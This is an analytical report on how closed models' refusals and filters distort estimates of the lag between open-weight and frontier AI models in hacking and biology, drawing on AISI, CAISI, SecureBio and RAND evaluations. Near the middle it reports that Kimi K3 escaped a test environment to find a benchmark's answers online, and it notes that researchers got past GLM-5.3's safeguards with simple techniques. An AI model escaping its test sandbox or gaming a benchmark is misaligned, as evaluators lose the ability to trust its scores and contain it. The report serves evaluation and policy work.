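BioTIER counts a generic reply as a refusal, but an incomplete reply with some substance as an answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same rule to a model called Beam and reports that Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts. That figure doesn't separate open refusals from replies that gave only general information.

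Under BioTIER's rule, o3 refused 73.1% of dangerous prompts and GPT-5 refused 73.4%, so the switch to safe completions hardly changed the refusal rate. A tester who counted only flat refusals might have found a large drop in that rate.

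## How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

Evaluators also compare models of different ages when they estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and they usually give the gap in months. This *capability lag* is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and a trailing model matching it. In hacking, defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have to secure their systems before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best and run it without a provider's filters. If an evaluator counts the closed models' refusals as failures, the lag looks shorter than it is.

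### Calculating a lag

An evaluator gives the same test to a trailing model and to a series of older frontier models, then looks for the earliest one that scored at least as well. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

Suppose the frontier's ability on a hacking test is 70% and has been rising by 3 points a month, and a new open-weight model scores 55%. The frontier passed 55% five months ago ((70 − 55) ÷ 3 = 5), so the open-weight model is five months behind.

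Now suppose that all the closed models refused 14% of the tasks, regardless of difficulty. Each then scores 0.86 times its ability, and needs an ability of 64% to score 55%. The frontier reached 64% only two months ago, so the lag reads as two months:

**measured lag = (frontier ability − open model's score ÷ (1 − refusal rate)) ÷ monthly gain**

| Refusal rate of all closed models | Ability needed to score 55% | Measured lag |
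|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 5 months |
| 5% | 57.9% | 4 months |
| 10% | 61.1% | 3 months |
| 14% | 64% | 2 months |
| 20% | 68.8% | under half a month |
| 25% | 73.3% | none, because the open model now scores highest |

The error is larger when progress is slow. If the frontier gained 6 points a month, a 14% refusal rate would hide only a month and a half of progress.

Refusals distort the estimated lag only when they come from closed models around the matching level. If closed models had started refusing only last month, an older model would still have passed 55% five months ago, so the lag would still be right, but the gap between today's scores would appear to be about 5 points instead of 15. An evaluator who retests old models through a service with new filters can still get the lag wrong.

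The estimated lag also depends on the best closed-model score at each date, so one developer's refusals have little effect on it if another developer has an equally capable model that answers.

### The UK's estimate of 4 to 7 months

The British government's main public estimate of this gap comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in two ways.

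It first gave them 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering (working out how a compiled program works) or breaking cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally need a decade or more in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens.

The institute also used *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself from start to finish. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

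| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on narrow tasks | Closest closed model on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The headline figure of 4 to 7 months comes from GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model can also stall on a network because it can't keep a long plan going, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

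These lags are coarse because an evaluator can match an open-weight model only with closed models that have been released. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart, so a small change in GLM-5.2's score could change its lag by about three months.

DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused narrow tasks, mainly in reverse engineering. The testers reran the refused tasks a few times until the model attempted them. Rerunning works when a model refuses inconsistently, but it wouldn't get past a filter that blocks the same request every time.

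AISI doesn't say how it set the closed models' safeguards. If it left them on and counted refusals as failures, the true lag is longer than 4 to 7 months. Two pieces of evidence suggest that refusals didn't matter much. AISI's joint test with the US government, published the same month, ran American models with their filters disabled. Also, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" up to step 11 and then stalled, so Opus 4.6 evidently got past that step. A filter that blocked attacks would probably have stopped it earlier.

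The missing detail matters more for the trend. In the worked example, a rise in refusals from zero to 14% cuts the measured lag by three months, about as much as the whole narrowing from 6–10 months to 4–7. If closed models became stricter between the two rounds of testing and the testers didn't correct for it, some or all of the narrowing could be an artefact of refusals. Open-weight models probably did catch up somewhat, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

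The estimate of 4 to 7 months also measures only how long closed models held a lead that GLM-5.2 has since erased. It doesn't predict how long their current lead will last. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. The estimate doesn't include those jumps because GLM-5.2 hadn't matched either model.

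The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Kimi K3 against American models with filters disabled

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is unusually clear about refusals. The evaluators disabled the "system-level safeguards" of the closed American models to reduce refusals and measure their full capability. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

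The main benchmark was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to *arbitrary code execution*, where an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The evaluators also ran "The Last Ones". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place:

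| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. The two best closed models managed six and seven.

Refusals had little effect on either side here, so this is the least distorted of the government comparisons. A small bias may remain, because disabling the filters doesn't undo refusal training and the evaluators say only that they reduced refusals. Any remaining refusals would have lowered the American models' scores, so the true gap would be slightly wider than measured.

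Leaving the filters on could easily have reversed the result. In CyberDualEval, five of seven closed models refused every request for a working attack, and a model that did the same on ExploitBench would score zero. On the network, even a fairly lenient filter would greatly reduce the number of steps a model completes. Suppose a model could always reach step 28 without a filter, but a filter had a 5% chance of ending the run at each step. The model would complete about 14.5 steps on average, fewer than Kimi K3's 17.

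The agencies didn't say how many months Kimi K3 lags behind the leading American models. They also didn't name those models, as Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, so nobody else can calculate the lag precisely. The Decoder considers the results consistent with the earlier lag of 4 to 7 months. To check this roughly, we need the scale that CAISI uses to combine benchmarks.

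### What 400 points mean

CAISI borrows its scale from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams in which questions differ in difficulty. In the version that CAISI uses, every AI model has one capability level, and every task has one difficulty level. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))**

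If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI fits all the capabilities and difficulties at once, choosing the values that best explain which models solved which tasks. It reports capability in points, scaled so that 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten and 200 more roughly triple them. For example, 400 more points would raise a model's odds on a task from even to 10 to 1, or a 91% chance.

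We can now calculate how many points a model loses by refusing tasks. A model with 70% ability has odds of 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33. If it refuses 14% of the tasks, its delivered score is 60.2%, and its odds appear to be 0.602 ÷ 0.398 = 1.51. That is lower by a factor of 1.54, which is a loss of 400 × log₁₀(1.54), or about 75 points.

The same refusal rate lowers a stronger model's score by more. Refusing 14% of tasks lowers the score by about 36 points for a model that could otherwise solve 30% of them, and by about 168 points for one that could solve 90%. Refusals therefore compress the top of the scale, where the closed models are.

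The fitting procedure can't detect this problem, though someone who read the logs would notice the refusals. In this simple version of the theory, a model's capability estimate depends on the weighted number of tasks it solved, not on which ones. A model that solves expert tasks and "fails" easy ones therefore gets the same estimate as a model that does the opposite.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the lag of eight months

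CAISI (2026) used this method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The estimate weights five domains equally: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

CAISI doesn't say whether it disabled the closed models' safeguards for this evaluation, or how it counted refusals. Its scores let us estimate how much this could matter. The frontier gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 57 a month. At that pace, a loss of 75 points would hide about 1.3 months of lag. (The loss was three months in the worked example because the imaginary frontier there improves much more slowly, by only about 22 points a month on this scale.)

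Even 1.3 months is probably an overestimate for this evaluation. If refusals affected only the hacking tasks, which make up a fifth of the total weight, they would lower the score by perhaps 15 to 30 points, equivalent to a week or two. Some of the science questions could also trigger biology filters, but mathematics and abstract puzzles shouldn't trigger any. The eight-month estimate may therefore be slightly too short, but refusals are unlikely to have changed it much.

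The choice of benchmarks made a far bigger difference. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that developers couldn't have trained on.

The hacking part of the evaluation was a set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a program to find hidden text. GPT-5.5 solved 71% and Opus 4.6 solved 46%. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and used the fitted scale to estimate a score of 32% on the whole set, so this figure is the least certain of the three.

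Refusals are hard to spot from scores alone. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and several other models on two hacking benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, Claude Opus 4 scored 66.7%, just ahead of GPT-5 at 65.6%. On Cybench, Opus 4 scored 46.9%, far behind GPT-5 (73.5%) and slightly behind OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss (49.5%). Refusals could explain Opus 4's lower Cybench score, but so could weaker skills in the areas Cybench tests, and CAISI published no refusal counts with the scores. GPT-5's score would still have set the frontier, so the measured lag of open-weight models would have been the same either way.

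We can use the same scale to estimate Kimi K3's lag. If we treat its ExploitBench score and the American average as success rates, their odds differ by a factor of 6.7, or about 330 points. At 57 points a month, that is a lag of nearly six months. This estimate is crude because ExploitBench gives partial credit and the monthly pace comes from all five domains. UK AISI and CAISI also warn that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking capability is less certain than their estimates for other models because it is based only on this benchmark.

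### The opposite bias: too little effort with open models

Closed models' refusals shorten the measured lag, but weak *elicitation* of open-weight models lengthens it. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by improving its instructions, giving it better tools or letting it try for longer. In the worked example, the measured lag grows by a month for every 3 points that weak elicitation takes off the open model's score.

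AISI says it made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models, and that its results therefore probably understate their maximum capability slightly. It did check whether the token limit affected the comparison. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

Better tools may matter more than longer attempts. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that an inexpensive harness then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk, because an attacker uses a model together with a harness and tools. If that holds more widely, a lag measured with a basic harness overstates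 how long defenders have.

Price also narrows the gap. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task in the UK tests and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could run DeepSeek about 45 times for every run of Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts are especially useful when a model succeeds only occasionally. If Kimi K3 completes "The Last Ones" in one run out of ten, ten independent runs have about a 65% chance of at least one success.

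Evaluators can't assume that the biases from refusals and from weak elicitation cancel out, because nobody has measured either well enough. They can remove most of the refusal bias by disabling the closed models' filters. To remove the elicitation bias, they would have to put as much work into the open-weight models as attackers would.

Cheating can also raise an open-weight model's score. In August 2026, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment and finding a benchmark's answers online.

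### Tests since August 2026

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and most hacking tests since then have focused on it. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports the company's results. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. On CyberGym, which also tests working with software flaws, it scored 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5.

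Mythos 5 is the right Claude model for this comparison because the public version, Fable 5, sends flagged hacking requests to a weaker model, which would have given GLM-5.3 a much larger lead. The CyberGym result still doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up overall. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, well below the 76.2% that the leading American models had averaged in July, although the company and the two governments may have run the benchmark differently.

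Two government bodies have published tests since August:

- CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on September 17 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of the model's ability to write attack code on October 30. It found more than twice the ability of the previous version, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.

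Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open-weight model reached this milestone about four months later. This doesn't mean the two models are equally good.

GLM-5.3 has some safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with safeguards. An evaluator who didn't use such techniques might record some refusals from GLM-5.3, and counting those as failures would make the model look further behind than it is.

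Private testers have also found that GLM-5.3 trails frontier models. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

The research group Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scores as well on this index as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. If refusals lowered the closed models' scores on any of the tests, the true gap is larger.

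This estimate of the lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in the October 23 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the best open-weight model matches the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from October 23 gives late March or April. GLM-5.3 was already two months old on October 23, so its lag at release would have been only four to five months. Counting back from its release gives January or February. The two readings differ by about as much as the narrowing that the UK institute reported.

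In November, the testing company Vals AI found a smaller gap in attacks on computer networks. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model scored only slightly below Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers to a limited group of users. A restricted model should refuse much less than OpenAI's public ones, so refusals are less likely to explain the near-tie. But a small gap in scores may not mean a short lag, because models can get similar scores when a test is too easy or too hard.

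### Lags in general capability

Open-weight models seem to be closer to the frontier in general than at hacking. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months using different data, the length of the tasks that models can complete.

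The most recent estimate, in AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis and includes only publicly available closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on December 3, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so the lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3, it had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

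Refusals should affect these general indices less than hacking tests, because most questions in the indices are about topics such as mathematics, coding or office work. Fallback is a bigger concern. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks, so both get blended scores. Raschka matched Kimi K3.1 Pro to Fable 5.1 and Ergo to Fable 5, and doesn't discuss fallback in either comparison.

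If Artificial Analysis scored the Fable models the same way on the Progress Index, the 64 days could be wrong in either direction as a measure of the models' own work:

- With blocked tasks counted as failures, Fable 5.1 might fall below 337. Kimi would then match a later closed model, and its lag would be shorter.
- With the filters disabled, the older Fable 5 might have reached 337. It scored at least 323, enough to match Ergo, so it needed at most 14 more points. Fable 5 came out on June 9, which would make Kimi's lag at release 148 days.

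A change of a few points in one model's score could more than double the estimated lag, but Raschka's figures don't show whether Fable 5's filters lowered its score by that much. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Open-weight models' longer lag in hacking than on general tests may be partly real and partly due to how the models are tested. Evaluators who disable filters for a hacking test measure the closed models' full lead, whereas general indices are usually based on the public versions. This difference alone would make open-weight models look further behind at hacking. But refusals are rare enough on general tests that open-weight models probably trail by more at hacking, at least up to the summer of 2026.

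### When a lower score really means lower ability

Closed models' refusals might even have limited Kimi K3's actual hacking ability. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain little about advanced hacking. This explanation is a guess based on an allegation, and Moonshot may instead have put less work into hacking than into coding.

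The next version improved enormously. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and said that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so as not to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

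| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |

The released version's score is 10.5% lower than that of the version without the cuts because Moonshot left out some of the material from which the model would have learned to attack software. A 10.5% refusal rate would have lowered the score by the same amount, but the released model is worse at attacking software, so it would be a mistake to correct its score upwards as one would for refusals. Its ability on this test is close to 81%, which is the number to use in calculating its lag.

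The difference between refusing and lacking the ability also matters for misuse. Someone with the weights of an open model can often train away its refusals cheaply and recover an ability the model already had. To gain the missing 9.5 points, they would have to teach Kimi K3.1 Pro something new, which takes suitable data and more computing power.

Removing the data lowered the model's score by about 140 points on the item response scale, but the released version still scored about 370 points higher than Kimi K3. Moonshot therefore gave up a little over a quarter of the improvement it could have had. The removal did little to hold back open-weight models as a group, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was already available and scored higher on the same test. The lag depends on the best open-weight model, so one developer's restraint changes it only if that developer is in the lead.

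## How far behind are open-weight models in biology and chemistry?

Before comparing Kimi K3 with American models at hacking, the UK and US testers disabled the American models' filters. Nobody has published a similar comparison for biology or chemistry, and the figures people quote for those fields usually come from general indices. SecureBio's article introducing BioTIER says that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones, but it gives no biology scores to support this. Epoch AI's estimate for general capability was also four months, and *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a weekly science round-up, warns that Epoch's estimate uses a generous definition of catching up. The four-to-eight-month gap in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also comes from outside data on overall performance.

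A biology estimate is harder to make partly because closed models refuse so much of the material. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions in SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens. Many of the important tests are also private. AISI withholds the details of its riskiest tasks to prevent misuse, and the research organisation RAND keeps some of its questions secret so that they stay valid. If a private test has no score for an older closed model, outsiders can't run the test to get one.

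The tests also tend to measure knowledge, whereas the worry is that models will give practical help in a laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Testers can measure hacking ability by having a model try to break into a simulated network, but they have no equally safe and cheap way to find out whether a model's advice would work at a laboratory bench.

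### RAND's tests of open and closed models

RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that gave closed and open-weight models the same biology tasks and reported refusals separately from mistakes. It tested four closed models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3) and three open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6), all released between February and April 2026. Each run of a task ended at the first refusal, whether by the model or by a filter.

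In the first part, models had to choose the specialist program that suits a given job. On 32 questions without context, six of the seven models scored above 80% in the multiple-choice format, and open-weight models did about as well as closed ones. On another 29 questions, which described a scenario with some element of risk, scores fell to roughly 30% to 70%, and the closed models refused far more often than the open-weight ones. The models also did worse on the scenario questions they answered, so refusals explain only part of the drop.

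In the second part, the models had to operate two published programs. One predicts which mutations help a virus escape the immune system. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 refused every attempt that involved a virus on the US government's list of dangerous agents, and GPT-5.5 completed only a few attempts with an influenza protein. Lee and colleagues expected these two models to be among the most capable in the study, but couldn't test them adequately.

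The other program designs proteins. Both models attempted a task that used a harmless fluorescent protein, though Opus 4.7 refused several times under one harness. The best open-weight models were about as reliable as the closed ones. Lee and colleagues warn that this doesn't show equal ability in biological design, because the task was too simple to reveal a gap. The sensitive tasks couldn't show how the strongest closed models compare either, because those models refused them.

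Easy tests are a wider problem in this field. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, the method behind CAISI's capability scale, to existing biology benchmarks. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that should, in theory, matter most for real-world risk. A lag calculated from the easy tasks would be close to zero even if open-weight models were far behind on the hard ones.

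Open-weight models do trail closed models in ordinary biomedical research, where filters are less likely to block answers. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce the findings of studies published after the models' training data ends. With the data and analysis tools, closed models passed an average of 89% of the 25 tasks, compared with 70% for open-weight models. With prior knowledge alone, the averages were 40% and 26%.

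These averages depend on which models are in each group, and the open-weight group includes a small model, Qwen3.8 27B. The best open-weight model, GLM 5.3, passed 81.3%, which is 13 points below GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash but ahead of the closed GPT-6 Luna (74.7%). The main results include no older closed models, so we can't tell from them how many months the 13-point gap represents.

### SecureBio's knowledge tests

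The best-known test of hazardous biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. Its questions are about fixing problems in virology experiments, a kind of practical skill that exam-style questions miss, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

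In the format SecureBio recommends, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model must select all the correct ones and no others. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and about 1 in 1,000 with ten, so guessing adds very little to the score, unlike on WMDP's four-option questions.

SecureBio has since built three similar tests. One covers routine molecular biology, another covers work with dangerous human pathogens, and the third, World-Class Biology, requires written answers to questions that only a few specialists could answer. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on all four tests in April 2026 and published its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* in June. OpenAI disabled its biology filters for both models, but the models could still refuse to answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the company Reflection ran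 the same tests in November on its own model, Beam, and 12 other open-weight models.

| Test | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 56.2% | about 60% | 33% |
| Human pathogens | Beam, 61% | 64.7% | none given | 31% |
| World-Class Biology | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 53.2% | 68% | 14% |
| Virology | GLM-5.2, 56.4% (text only) | 52.0% (with images) | about 54% | 21–22% |

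Open-weight models now score well above the human reference on all four tests. The virology scores for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 come from different tests, because Reflection left out the 172 questions that need images. GLM-5.2's higher score therefore doesn't show that it is ahead of GPT-5.5.

The other rows are only roughly comparable. Reflection and SecureBio used different set-ups. In Reflection's tests, three open-weight models graded the World-Class Biology answers, and one of them, Kimi K2.6, is the predecessor of the top scorer. SecureBio's own figures for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology also differ. The April report lists 53.2%, but the June report lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 68%, about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. Differences of a few points in this table therefore mean very little.

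Refusals have little effect on the GPT-5.5 scores because the filters were off. SecureBio saw no refusals on the virology and molecular biology tests, 0.1% on the pathogen test and 4.9% on World-Class Biology. Reflection counted every refusal by an open-weight model as a wrong answer, but this probably lowered their scores only slightly. Beam refused 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions, the second-highest rate in the group, and leaving those out raises its score only from 37.9% to 39.8%.

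Refusals matter much more when a model has to carry out sensitive work. One task in ABC-Bench, a molecular-biology test by Liu and colleagues, concerns the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused the task outright with its trained refusals in place, while a version without them got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. Among Reflection's open-weight models, Kimi K3 led with 46.2%. Counting refusals as failures would rank the refusing version of GPT-5.6 Sol below Kimi K3, even though the other version set the record.

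Excluding refusals can go wrong here too, because a model may refuse and help in the same reply. In SecureBio's protein-design tests, GPT-5.5 often declined a task, suggested a safer alternative and then gave much of what the original task required. On one task it stated a refusal in every run and still earned points. Scoring each refusal as zero would underestimate what the model delivered, and dropping the refusals would leave no data for that task.

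High knowledge scores also don't guarantee practical help. Beam and Kimi K3 scored within a point of each other on the pathogen test, and Reflection then compared them in a small trial with 20 people with no scientific education. Each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only one of the two models. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would be about 1.1. The trial is far too small to rank the two models, and it included no closed model.

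### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, its first open-weight language model in years, OpenAI estimated what a determined attacker could get the model to do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, gave it web browsing, and compared it with o3 and with other open-weight models of the time.

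The specially trained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what such models could do.

These results suggest a minimum lag of almost four months in August 2025, because even a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had pushed as far as it could was still behind o3, a closed model released in April. The direction of this result doesn't depend on how OpenAI treated any refusals by o3, because counting them as failures could only have made o3's lead look smaller.

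The comparison with other open-weight models is less reliable. OpenAI put special effort into training gpt-oss, and the same training might have raised the other models' scores too. OpenAI also ran the study itself and wanted to release the model, and the models compared are now more than a year old.

### When the knowledge was never there

A developer can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with material on cyberattacks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In biology, the main experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of those threats, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

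O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens. Their resistance was more than ten times that achieved by existing methods that developers apply after training. An important weakness was that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

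Data filtering may be less dependable for models trained on biological sequences, such as DNA, than for those trained on text. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that filtering can be bypassed by further training or by probing, which means reading out what a model's internal states already contain.

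Two open-weight models can get the same low score on a test about pathogens for different reasons. Suppose both score 30%. Model A refuses half of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right. Model B answers every question but gets 70% wrong because its developer filtered its training data.

| | Model A (refuses) | Model B (filtered) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered score | 30% | 30% |
| Likely ability | about 60%, if refusals are unrelated to difficulty | 30% |
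| Score to use for the lag | about 60% | 30% |
| If someone trains away the refusals | rises to about 60% | stays near 30% |
| If someone adds a search tool | may rise | may rise considerably |

Model B's score, like Kimi K3.1 Pro's, needs no correction for refusals. But the 30% measures only what the model can do on its own. A government that wants to know how much model B could help an attacker should also test it with search tools, since the attacker would have them.

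Beam resembles model A. It refused 64.6% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, the second-highest rate in Reflection's comparison after Muse Glimmer's 77.1%, yet it scored highest on the pathogen test. Its training had therefore taught it to withhold knowledge that it still had. Reflection filtered personal data and sexual content from the training text, and says it will add filters for specific harms in future.

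A model that withholds knowledge by giving vague answers can be hard to tell from a filtered one. Testing a version that no longer refuses, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would settle most cases, because the score should rise sharply if the model was withholding knowledge and hardly change if it was filtered.

### Is there a lag in months?

AISI's trends report tracks how quickly the frontier has moved by comparing models released from 2022 to October 2025 with people who have PhDs or similar experience. These experts scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions. The best models scored about 40% below the experts' level in 2022, first passed it in early 2024, and were up to 60% above it by 2025, which means a top score of about 61%. Chemistry was behind but catching up quickly.

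The report also found that people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol when they used frontier models instead of the internet alone. These trends follow the best model of any kind, so they don't show when open-weight models reached the same levels.

The newer SecureBio tests allow some rough calculations, and they disagree widely:

- **Molecular biology.** Kimi K3 scored 59.3% and came out on July 16, 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored about 60% and came out on June 26. That makes the lag about three weeks if no earlier closed model had reached 59.3%.
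- **World-Class Biology.** Kimi K3 scored 47.9%. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, had already scored 63.2% on the questions it answered, so the lag is at least seven months.
- **Human pathogens.** None of the open-weight models that Reflection tested in November had matched the 64.7% that GPT-5.5 scored in April. At that level the lag was already more than six months. But the test has only 100 questions, so chance could account for Beam's shortfall of less than 4 points.

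Refusals add almost a year of uncertainty to the estimated lag. On the molecular biology test, Claude Opus 4 refused over half the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If we include that partial result, a closed model had passed GPT-5.5's 56.2% by May 2025, about 14 months before Kimi K3 reached that level. If we exclude it and count from GPT-5.5 instead, the lag is about three months.

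In World-Class Biology, GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% on the questions it answered, 8 points more than Kimi K3. But it refused about 16% of the test, so its delivered score would be about 47%, slightly below Kimi K3's. With delivered scores, the minimum lag would remain seven months only because GPT-5.2 Pro's would still be about 53%.

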